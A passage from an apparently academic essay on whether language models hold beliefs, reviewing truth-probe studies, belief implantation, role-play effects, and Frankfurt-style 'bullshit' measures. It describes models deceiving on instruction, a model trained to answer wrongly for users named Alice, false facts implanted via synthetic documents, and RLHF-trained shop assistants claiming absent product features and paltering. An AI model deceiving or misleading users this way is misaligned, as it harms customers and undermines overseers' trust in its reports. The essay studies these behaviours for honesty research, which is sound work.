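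Irrelevant text also changed the probabilities the probes assigned. For logistic probes trained without premises, random characters or an unrelated sentence had about as much effect as a relevant premise. For those trained with premises, irrelevant text had between half and three quarters as much effect. It changed the model's own probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" at least as easily, so the problem may lie in the model and not only in the probes.

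Schouten and colleagues also compared OLMo-7B before and after it was trained to follow instructions. In its later layers, the instruction-trained version depended more on whether the prompt accepted or rejected a premise. The researchers suggest that this training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

In a final experiment, they pushed Llama-2-13B's activations at the premise towards falsehood and measured the effect on the statement that followed. Statements the premise supported became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and statements it contradicted became more probable. If later tokens had simply copied the push, both kinds would have become less probable. The model therefore seems to use the signal for one sentence when it evaluates the next. This is closer to how beliefs work than a change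 in a "TRUE" or "FALSE" verdict is.

### An instruction to deceive

An instruction to lie gives no evidence about the world, so it shouldn't affect a belief. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under three instructions: to be honest, to be dishonest and answer incorrectly, or simply to assess the statement. With the simple instruction, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 97% of plain factual statements correctly. When told to deceive, it labelled only 10% correctly. Gemma-2-9B fell from 98% to 16%. Other models followed the instruction to deceive less often, and Mistral-7B still labelled 92% correctly.

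Linear probes on the Llama and Gemma models predicted the answer under all three instructions, most accurately around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal remains and that later processing selects the opposite word, though they acknowledge their probes can't prove this.

The inference is weak because the probes predicted the model's answer instead of the statement's truth. When a model reverses nearly every answer, a probe for "about to say False" and a probe for "true" classify statements almost identically. The researchers also trained a separate probe for each instruction, so the truth direction could have reversed between instructions without affecting any probe's accuracy. In plots of Llama's activations, true and false city sentences still formed separate groups under the instruction to deceive. This shows that the model still distinguished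 them, but not that it still represented the true ones as true.

The study also used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For the city sentences, the features differed most between honest and deceptive instructions around layers 10 to 15 of Llama's 32. The difference would probably peak later if the model changed only its choice of word at the end. Training a probe under one instruction and applying it unchanged under another would better test whether the signal survives.

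### Conversations that reverse the signal

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They paired yes-or-no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", with both possible answers and trained a logistic probe on the activation at "Yes" or "No" to detect the factual answer. They then put new questions after a short exchange in which the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave two wrong answers, including that the largest US companies are all based in Antarctica. The probe scored the false answers to the new questions above the true ones.

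The probe may have learned which answer is appropriate in the conversation, which matches the truth only when the model is supposed to be truthful. So the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data, with the same factual labels, and obtained a direction that marked the factual answer with or without the game. They measured how well it separated answers by

$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\big[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\big]$$

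where $\phi$ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^{-}$ is the other one. A negative margin means that the probe favours the false answers overall.

They next gave Gemma two conversations it had not written, presented as its own. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about each conversation's topic became negative. The accuracy of Gemma's answers also fell, from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

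The consciousness questions are harder to interpret because some philosophers would consider it unsettled whether Gemma has subjective experiences. The researchers counted "No" as the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" They included the chakra conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous.

If Gemma had been persuaded, these reversals would be a change of belief, though a badly justified one. Several further results make this less likely:

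- In a scripted debate between two models about whether they were conscious, the signal switched back and forth with the side that was speaking.
- Science fiction stories had much weaker effects, including one about a language model that becomes conscious.
- When a user said the chakra conversation had been an evaluation and the model then criticised its own replies, the signal moved part of the way back.

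Lampinen, Shanahan and colleagues think the signal depends on the role the model is playing. The debate is their best evidence. Each turn adds arguments that could change a believer's mind, but someone who weighed those arguments wouldn't keep switching to agree with whoever was speaking.

The signal stayed stable for general facts, which also helps narrow down what it could be. If Gemma's signal only marked whether a text was reliable, as the one in Ravfogel and colleagues' small network did, the false claims about chakras should have weakened it for statements about physics too.

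The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the signal in the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. So a larger model's signal isn't necessarily more stable, although the smallest model may just have followed the conversations less well. The researchers tested only a few conversations. They also measured the signal after an answer had been given, so they couldn't tell whether it helped produce that answer.

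The steering experiments used a different direction, taken from the token before the answer. Without a conversation, pushing along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes". After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer "No" to the chakra questions. The push had similar effects before and after the consciousness conversation. A direction's effect can therefore depend on context, but a researcher can't assume that every conversation will change it.

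### Playing a historical figure

Casting a model as a character seems to affect the signal much less. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B the roles of ten historical people, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five typical figures of past eras, such as a Renaissance adviser. For each character, they collected 120 claims that the character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. They compared these with 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

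They used several methods to produce a character. The simplest was to describe the person in a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. Another was to put up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt. In persona fine-tuning, they trained the model on 300 replies in character. In character training, they wrote a short description of the character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer replies that fitted this description, and then trained the model on the character's descriptions of itself.

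For comparison, they fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. This kind of training can make a model express harmful views on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Afterwards, 6% of Llama's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned.

To compare models, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled each probe's score $z$ so that the average false statement is at 0 and the average true one at 1:

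$$s=\frac{z-\bar z_{\text{false}}}{\bar z_{\text{true}}-\bar z_{\text{false}}}$$

If false statements average −2 and true ones average 3, a claim that scores −1 is at 0.2 on a scale from 0 (the false average) to 1 (the true average). If training raises the claim's score to −0.75, it moves to 0.25, a shift of 0.05.

They also tested behaviour. They wrote a false claim into the model's own reply, objected, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and counted how often the model defended the claim. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim and checked whether the model reasoned from the claim.

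| Training | Shift towards true, Llama | Shift towards true, Qwen | Defended, Llama | Defended, Qwen | Reasoned from the claim, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.04 | 14.2% | 17.3% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 (beyond matched claims) | 0.089 (beyond matched claims) | 62.3% | 41.6% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 0.15 | 56% | 43% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning changed what the models said far more than it changed the signal. The fine-tuned Llama identified itself as the character 98% of the time, yet the false beliefs of the character's era reached only 0.43 on the scale, compared with 0.86 for true claims the character would also have accepted. When challenged, it defended the true claims 65% of the time but often withdrew a false one while staying in character, as an actor playing Darwin would if he didn't believe in the aether.

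The role did have some effect on the signal. Under every method, it raised the probes' scores for the character's false beliefs relative to their scores for the matched claims. In the persona-tuned Llama models, the score also helped predict whether the model would defend a claim. The models defended claims scoring one standard deviation below average about 7% of the time, and those scoring one standard deviation above average about 27% of the time.

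The character-training figures are not quite comparable with the others in the table, because they measure how much further the character's beliefs moved towards "true" than the matched false claims did. Llama's 0.124 also comes from layer 30. Sturgeon and colleagues found that when statements appeared in chat format, their original probe, trained on plain text, performed at chance around that layer but had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56. The comparison is fairer at layer 56, where character training produced a difference of 0.201 and persona fine-tuning one of −0.029.

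The figure of 0.201 depends on the probe. Character training rotated Llama's truth direction, so the researchers retrained the probe on each trained model to get this figure. The difference was 0.04 with the original probe, and 0.39 with the original direction but new end points for the scale. All three differences are positive, which supports some change in the signal, but its size is uncertain. The model's behaviour clearly changed, since the character-trained Llama denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

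The results for bad medical advice also need care, because the shifts and the defence rates cover different sets of statements. The shifts of 0.28 and 0.15 are for false claims about historical evils, such as denials of the Holocaust, and for praise of those responsible for atrocities. The defence rates cover all 13 categories in the experiment, including simple falsehoods such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". The misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, though Llama's signal for plain facts moved by only 0.01. A model can therefore learn to defend a claim without representing it as true, so a high defence rate alone is weak evidence of belief.

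Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand and acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or how likely a statement is to appear. They argue that the probes aren't detecting what the character would say, because the direction separating a character's beliefs from the matched claims is almost perpendicular to the truth direction. Ying and colleagues' work on transfer showed why an ordinary cosine between the two directions is poor evidence for this. Better evidence is that 61% of the character-training difference in Llama and 78% in Qwen remained after Sturgeon and colleagues removed the character's direction from the activations.

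### Facts implanted by training

A developer can also try to change one fact without changing the character. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared three methods:

- **Prompting.** Another model, Claude, wrote 20 system prompts arguing for the false fact, and the researchers used the most convincing one.
- **Direct editing.** A method called AlphaEdit changed the weights associated with particular facts, for example replacing 350°F with 450°F as the best temperature for baking cakes.
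- **Training on synthetic documents.** The researchers trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the false fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They tested whether the model would use a fact when the prompt didn't mention it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that figure when it writes code for a smart oven, and should allow for hotter ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. They also tested whether the model would stick to the fact when challenged. They told it that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns.

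Direct editing did poorly throughout. Prompted models applied the false facts to new tasks but often gave them up under pressure. Models trained on synthetic documents both applied and defended the facts, unless the facts were too implausible. Longer reasoning made little difference. A Qwen3-32B model trained to accept that cakes should be baked at 450°F considered 350°F in its reasoning, noted that this was common advice, and still chose 450°F.

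Slocum and colleagues then tested the activations with a standard truth probe, trained on ordinary facts. It classified most of the implanted facts as true and the facts they had replaced as false. A second, stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B, in which the researchers had implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones. They trained probes to separate false statements from true ones, implanted or not, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The table shows the results for facts implanted using synthetic documents.

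| Kind of false fact | Example | Under pressure | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Held | Missed every one |
| Plausible earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Detected |
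| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Sometimes failed | Detected |

The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. That looks more like acceptance than belief, since whether the model treated the law as true depended on the task.

A probe that detects an implanted fact doesn't show that the model disbelieves it, because the probe might be detecting traces of the training documents' style. Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. To reduce this problem, they also implanted true facts, which a probe that detected only synthetic training would misclassify.

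It is also unclear whether the training gave the models a reason to change their beliefs. The training worked better when a model already considered the false version more probable, which is how evidence should affect a believer. But it worked about equally well whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none, whereas a careful reader would give more weight to a credible source. Training may therefore implant a belief more by repetition and consistency than by anything the model treats as evidence.

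The standard probe also scored most facts implanted by prompting as true, which seems to conflict with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that prompts hardly change the signal. The prompts' different content is a more likely explanation than the statement's position in the conversation, which probably isn't the reason because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they used Slocum and colleagues' format. The prompt "You are Charles Darwin" gives no reason to believe in the aether, whereas Slocum and colleagues' prompts contained arguments for the fact that the probe then tested. If the model treats such a prompt as testimony, it is reasonable for the signal to change, and for the model to reconsider when someone objects.

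### Whose belief a probe measures

A model may represent someone else's beliefs. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, probed models for what other people believe and found that larger and fine-tuned models represented these beliefs better. The representations changed with the prompt's wording, but editing the activations could correct a model's wrong inferences about someone's beliefs. A probe that labels a statement "true" might therefore be detecting what the model takes to be true, what the character it is playing would say, or what the participants in the conversation have treated as settled.

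These possibilities lead to different predictions about a claim that a character has just asserted.

| Whose belief the probe measures | After the conversation ends and a new one starts | When an opponent speaks in the same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The model's | No change | No change |
| The character's | Depends on the new character | Changes to the opponent's view |
| The conversation's | Disappears | No change |

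No single row fits all the results. Gemma's verdicts on general science fit the first row, and its verdicts on consciousness during the debate fit the second. The chakra results fit either the second or the third, since only one side made claims. In Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments, a persona prompt had little effect, which suggests that the probe mostly measured something in the weights that character training and synthetic documents could change.

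So the same probe may measure the model's view of one statement and the character's view of another. Representationalists could count only the stable readings as the model's beliefs. Interpretationists can attribute some beliefs to the weights and others to a single run, as they can with Smolin and Wilder's results.

The difference between the Darwin and chakra results remains unexplained. The models and probes differed, and so did the text that came before the test. Sturgeon and colleagues' system prompts described a person without stating his false beliefs, while in the chakra conversation the model repeatedly asserted claims about chakras. If a model playing Darwin argued for the aether over ten turns and the signal for the aether then reversed, the cause would be what the model had said in the role, not the role alone.

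Even if a probe's reading stays the same in every role, it may reflect only the beliefs of a chat model's default assistant, not those of the model as a whole. The assistant is a character created by training, and it would agree with the model's Darwin character about most everyday facts. A probe can't separate the assistant's beliefs from the model's on statements that every character would accept. Statements about the aether are more informative because Darwin and the assistant disagree about them, and on those the signal stayed closer to the assistant's view.

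## What a model needs in order to disregard a fact

A model that plays Darwin and defends the aether says something false without necessarily lying. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* distinguishes speakers by how they relate to the truth. Suppose a salesman tells a customer that a phone supports 5G when it doesn't. If he knows it doesn't, he is lying. If he misread the specifications, he is mistaken. If he never checked and would have said so either way, he is bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense.

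A liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, but a bullshitter doesn't and may say something true by luck. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt writes that lies misrepresent the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them, whereas a bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise". A bullshitting salesman, for example, pretends to be informing the customer when he is only trying to sell a phone.

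### The charge that ChatGPT bullshits

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that ChatGPT is neither lying nor hallucinating when it produces false claims. They call its output bullshit because such programs can't care about truth, and because their designers built them to produce text that looks like statements of fact without any concern for truth.

Hicks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Hard bullshit requires an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing, while soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, which would include its true statements.

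A machine that puts random messages in fortune cookies also lacks concern for truth, but it doesn't disregard any facts. The salesman does disregard a fact, because he understands the question and could have looked at the box. If "without concern for truth" covers the cookie machine, then ChatGPT may well produce soft bullshit, but the label doesn't distinguish it from a device with no information about the world. If the phrase means that the speaker disregards facts, then ChatGPT can bullshit only if it has some notion of fact. Someone who thinks that language models have no beliefs can therefore make the charge only in the weaker sense.

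Whether a model can be concerned with truth is also partly an empirical question. If an internal state marks claims as true or false and helps determine what the model writes, the model's output depends on truth in something like the way an honest speaker's does. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Machine Bullshit*. They examine how a model represents reality, which they call its effective belief, and which outcomes it prioritises. They reject the view that, because AI has no beliefs, AI bullshit depends on the designers' intentions.

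### Four conditions for a usable notion of fact

Suppose a model says that a phone supports 5G, and a researcher wants to know whether the model is mistaken, lying or bullshitting. She uses a probe to read one of the model's internal states and compares the reading with the claim. For her to learn anything from the comparison, the state has to meet four conditions.

The model's internal state must mark whether a claim is true, not something that usually accompanies truth, such as popular belief. If it marked popular belief, a model that correctly denied that Napoleon was unusually short would appear to be lying, because its state would mark the claim as true.

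The model's internal representation of the fact must also stay the same when its output contradicts the fact. In Gemma 3 27B, the truth signal for claims about chakras reversed after a conversation in which the model appeared to endorse them. If the representation always changes to match what the model has said, researchers can't use it to tell whether the model disregarded a fact or made an honest mistake.

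A model can disregard a fact only if the process that produces its output can read the internal state that represents the fact. A salesman can't disregard a specification sheet in a safe he can't open. The probe's score for "Volvo Buses" in Gemma 2 9B doesn't show that the model disregarded the right answer, because the activation the probe scored existed only after the researchers supplied that answer.

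Finally, the state must be distinct from what the user or a character believes. If it tracked the user's opinion, a model that agreed with everything the user said would look sincere.

Researchers can easily pick the wrong task when testing the requirement that the model can read the state. Herrmann and Levinstein's use test checks whether changing a state changes the output. A bullshitter would fail this test on the claim in question, since he would say the same thing whatever the fact was. So a failure may mean that the model can't read the state, or that it can but doesn't. To tell which, researchers need another task in which the same state does affect the output. For example, they might ask the model to fill in a comparison chart of phones and see whether changing the state changes the entry for 5G.

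An interpretationist doesn't need to identify an internal state to say that a model disregards a fact. If a model filling in a chart correctly lists a phone as lacking 5G, but tells customers that the phone has it, its behaviour shows that it can use the fact and sometimes doesn't.

### Lies, errors, stories and suppositions

The table applies this to the false claim "The phone supports 5G", for a model whose internal state meets all four conditions.

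| Case | How the state marks the claim | What the model's words follow |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | True | The state |
| Lie | False | The state, in reverse |
| Bullshit | True, false or neither | Whatever serves the model's purpose |
| Sycophancy | False | The user's opinion |
| Fiction | False | The story |
| Supposition | False | The premise, until someone withdraws it |

A lie and an error can have the same wording, so only the model's internal state distinguishes them. Sycophancy is harder to classify because an expert user's opinion may change what the model believes, in which case its agreement is sincere. The weak probe results on Llama-3.3-70B's sycophantic answers do not rule this out.

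The table doesn't separate fiction from bullshit that happens to contradict the state. They differ because a novelist isn't asserting anything, and no state that marks truth will reveal that. Models seem to recognise this difference in other speakers, since they accepted Robin's paradoxical sentences far more often when she was reading from a worksheet. As a check, Zheng and colleagues kept her in the same classroom but had her say "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", a sentence whose first half was her own remark. With reasoning on, acceptance of this sentence fell by 4 percentage points, so the classroom alone doesn't explain the effect. But the experiment doesn't show whether models mark their own output as assertion or performance.

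Researchers can use supposition to test cleanly whether the state keeps its value. They could ask a model to suppose that the phone has 5G and work out how long a film would take to download, then withdraw the supposition and ask whether the phone would suit someone who needs 5G. A model with a usable notion of fact should reason from the supposition that the phone has 5G in the first task, and from the fact that it doesn't in the second. A probe could show whether the state stayed at "false" throughout.

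If the model has no information about the phone, the state should mark the claim as neither true nor false. Any confident answer is then a guess or bullshit, but it can't be a lie about the phone. A probe with only two categories would miss this case. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's third signal could be such a mark, though it may only detect unfamiliar names.

### A character's belief and reality

The best evidence that models keep facts apart from characters' beliefs comes from *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026). Models read texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", with the two sentences in random order, and then completed either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The main tests used base versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, with worked examples in the prompt.

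To find out how the models did this, the researchers used a form of activation patching that copies only the part of an activation lying along a few directions. Suppose Anna believes the cup is blue in one text and red in another. The researchers copy that part of the activation from the "red" run into the "blue" run and see whether the model's answer changes to "red". They train the directions to make the swap work as reliably as possible, while keeping the model's weights fixed.

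Directions trained on questions about Anna's belief also changed the answers to questions about reality, and vice versa. The transferred effect was 95% of the full effect in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B. These directions therefore encode the colour but not whether it is the believed or the real one. Steele and colleagues call them a value slot.

The model selects between belief and reality at the end of the question. The researchers took activations from a text about a different object in a different colour, such as one in which someone believes a hat is green, and copied a few directions from them into the last token of a question about the cup. Directions from a text about belief changed the answer from "red", the cup's real colour, to "blue", the colour someone believed it was. Directions from a text about reality did the reverse. This happened in every case in all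 three model families. The model never answered with the colour from the other text, which it would have done if the directions had carried the colour.

The researchers call these directions routers, one for belief and one for reality. The models also rely on them when nobody has copied anything. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B cut its correct answers about the character's belief from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router cut its correct answers about reality from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

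In a further test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe on the colour words identified perfectly, at every layer from 1 to 28, whether a colour came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. But the directions that controlled the colour in the answer did not make this distinction. The probe's accuracy therefore does not show that the model labels each colour and uses the label when it answers.

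Steele and colleagues also tested beliefs that the text didn't state. In one example, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. Models with three billion parameters did poorly or tended to repeat the last colour, but those with seven billion reliably answered that Carol thinks the cup is blue. When the researchers changed which painter the observer saw, Qwen2.5-7B's answer changed in 99% of cases. Directions trained on stated beliefs also largely worked on these inferred ones.

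So these models can represent a character's belief separately from what is real in the text, and the process that produces the answer can read either one. These abilities meet most of what the conditions on reading and separation require. But "real" here means only what the narrator says is real. The models had no other information about the cup, so they may have been choosing between Anna's version and the narrator's.

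A better test would use a fact that the model learned in training. Given "Anna believes Paris is in France. In reality Paris is in Peru", the reality router might produce "Peru". That would mean it routes the narrator's version, and the model's own information about Paris is somewhere else. The researchers report in a companion paper that the same mechanism handles counterfactual, fictional and past or future situations, which suggests that reality may be one perspective among several. Reality still has a privileged position, since the models gave the real colour 75% to 100% of the time when the question was just "The cup is". The texts were short and built from a few templates, mostly about colours. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of this amounts to belief.

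### A user's belief and fact

Models have more trouble with the beliefs of the person they are talking to. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises a study in which Suzgun, Zou and colleagues tested 24 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, on 13,000 questions. In some questions the model had to verify a statement, and in others it had to acknowledge someone's belief. If a user writes "I believe that Napoleon was unusually short" and asks whether they believe it, the right answer is yes, whether or not Napoleon was short.

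| Measure | Models from GPT-4o onwards | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on true statements | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on false statements | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| Reduction for false beliefs, "I believe that…" | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| Reduction for false beliefs, "Mary believes that…" | 1.6% | 15.5% |

The newer models had little difficulty with Mary's belief, so they can distinguish belief from fact, but they seem to have failed to do so when the believer was the user. Nature Asia reports that the models corrected the user's belief instead of acknowledging it. This error is the opposite of sycophancy, in which a model's answer follows the user's belief instead of the fact.

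Steele and colleagues' models tend to give the real colour by default, which suggests an explanation. A question about the user's own belief may activate the router for reality, perhaps because training has taught the model to treat anything a user believes as a claim to check. Researchers could test this by running the cup experiment with "I believe the cup is blue" and seeing whether copying in the belief router restores the right answer.

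These errors are hard to reconcile with the view that a model's output has no connection with truth. A model that corrects a falsehood without being asked gives the truth too much weight for the task. But corrections of popular myths are common on the internet, so a model could produce them by association. Wrong sums would make a better test. If a user says "I believe that 48,271 plus 3,906 is 52,179" and the model corrects the last digit, it can't be repeating a correction it has often read.

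### Measuring indifference

Liang and colleagues propose a measure of how far a model's claims depend on what it takes to be true. For each statement, $p$ is the model's credence that the statement is true, and $y$ is 1 if the model claims that it is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. Their Bullshit Index is

$$\text{BI}=1-|r|, \qquad r=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average credence in statements the model calls true, $\mu_0$ is the average for those it calls false, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the credences, and $q$ is the share of statements it calls true. This $r$ is the ordinary correlation between credence and claim. An index of 0 means the claims follow the credences perfectly, and 1 means they are unrelated.

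The table works this out for four invented speakers. They all have the same credences in four statements.

| Speaker | Credence 0.9 | Credence 0.7 | Credence 0.3 | Credence 0.1 | $r$ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | "True" | "True" | "False" | "False" | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Lying | "False" | "False" | "True" | "True" | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| Indifferent | "True" | "False" | "False" | "True" | 0 | 1 |
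| Eager to say yes | "True" | "True" | "True" | "False" | 0.73 | 0.27 |

For the honest speaker, $\mu_1$ is 0.8, $\mu_0$ is 0.2 and $\sigma$ is 0.316, so $r$ is (0.6 ÷ 0.316) × 0.5 = 0.95. The liar's claims depend on his credences just as closely, so his $r$ differs only in sign. A mistaken speaker who sincerely reports his credences also gets a low index, because the formula doesn't include the facts. These results match Frankfurt's distinction well.

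The index can't distinguish indifference from selective lying. The claims in the "indifferent" row could also come from someone who pays close attention to the truth but is honest about two of the statements and lies about the other two. The eager speaker isn't indifferent either, since he still says no when he is nearly certain that a statement is false, yet his lower threshold raised his index 0.22 above the honest speaker's. For a salesman who says yes to everything, $\mu_0$ doesn't exist, so the index is undefined.

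### Training a shop assistant to please

Liang and colleagues used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give responses that people rate highly. They tested versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B trained for users' immediate satisfaction.

In the main experiment, the model helps a customer in a virtual shop choose among three products. The customer sees only the prices, while the model also has information about features, such as whether a phone supports 5G. The researchers listed the feature the customer wanted as present or absent in the cheapest product, or left it unlisted, which gave 3,600 scenarios. Another language model classified the assistant's claims. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B told the customer that the product had the feature.

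| The feature is | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unlisted | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before the training, the model claimed the feature 76 percentage points more often when it was present than when it was absent. After the training, the gap was 30 points. A completely indifferent speaker would have no gap, and a consistent liar would have a negative one, so the trained model is somewhere between honest and indifferent. The "unlisted" row comes closest to Frankfurt's salesman who never checked, because the model was given no fact to lie about and still claimed the feature.

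The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. Some of the rise could reflect a lower threshold for saying yes, as with the eager speaker.

The researchers measured the model's credences by asking it a multiple-choice question about the feature and taking the probability it gave to the first token of its answer, rather than by using a probe. The index therefore compares two kinds of output. Unlike a probe, this method shows that information about the feature can reach the output. But it doesn't show that the information was available while the model was writing to the customer. A probe applied at the word "5G" in the sales reply could test that.

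The researchers also counted other kinds of misleading responses, including paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. In the shop, paltering rose by 57.8% after RLHF, and its estimated harm to customers nearly doubled. The index doesn't detect paltering, because a palterer's claims all match his credences. Paltering also fits poorly with indifference to truth, because a speaker who mentions only the facts that favour a sale has to distinguish them from falsehoods and unfavourable facts. However, a model could do this by copying the attractive entries from its list of features.

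These counts are less reliable than the claims about features. People who labelled the same responses agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance, although the language model that did the counting matched the majority label 70% to 90% of the time. The effects were also much smaller outside the shop. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the four types of misleading language rose by 7.9% to 9.9%. The large effects may therefore depend on training a small model for immediate satisfaction and testing it on sales, where a pleasing answer often conflicts with a true one.

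### Lies, reflexes and roles

A model that says something it represents as false may not be trying to deceive anyone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as either strategic deception or honesty.

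They compare three kinds of deceiver. A stick insect fools predators with the shape of its body and can't stop doing so. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then play in the garden. It may whine only because whining has opened the door before. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. One can test whether the dog is more like the poker player by seeing what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably just learned a habit.

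Language models can learn such habits too. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. The model was probably responding to the name, not trying to make Alice believe anything. The shop assistant could be similar, since RLHF may have taught it to say yes whenever a customer asks about a feature. To test this, researchers could have the customer mention that she has read the specifications and knows the phone lacks 5G. A strategic liar would then have no reason to keep claiming that the phone has it, but a model acting out of habit might still do so.

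Roles cause a different problem. One scenario in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that everything was secure, but also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. After they told it to stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini. They acknowledge that such questions may prompt a model to consider whether a scenario is fictional.

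A truth probe probably could not distinguish an actor's lines from a liar's claims, because it would mark both as false. Sturgeon and colleagues found that role-play prompts changed what Llama 3.3 70B said but had little effect on its truth signal.

A false answer can also be a clumsy way of following instructions. In another test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help him make a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan. A model trying to deceive him would be unlikely to tell him that. The wrong letter may have been the closest Gemma could get to refusing within his instructions, although Smith and colleagues note that it might instead have been attempting a deception it couldn't sustain.

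In other cases, the prompt may have changed what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very difficult to make the model say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. They infer that the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, which would make "I am Qwen" an error rather than a lie.

They also consider the simpler target of detecting any statement a model makes that it believes is false, whatever the purpose. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic lies, and a model that deceives strategically must be capable of them. A palterer, who misleads with true statements, would escape such a detector at first. Questioning might still expose him, since he would have to admit that the fund is risky or say something he knows is false.

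But this approach still requires researchers to know what the model believes at that moment. Training a model to give Alice wrong answers might have left its beliefs unchanged, or it might have taught the model that different answers are right for Alice. A probe could distinguish these possibilities if researchers knew that its reading stays the same when a model says the opposite of what it believes. To establish that, they need examples of models doing so, but the labels of those examples are in doubt. The shop example partly avoids this problem because the fact is written in the prompt, and researchers can check with a separate task that the model can use it.
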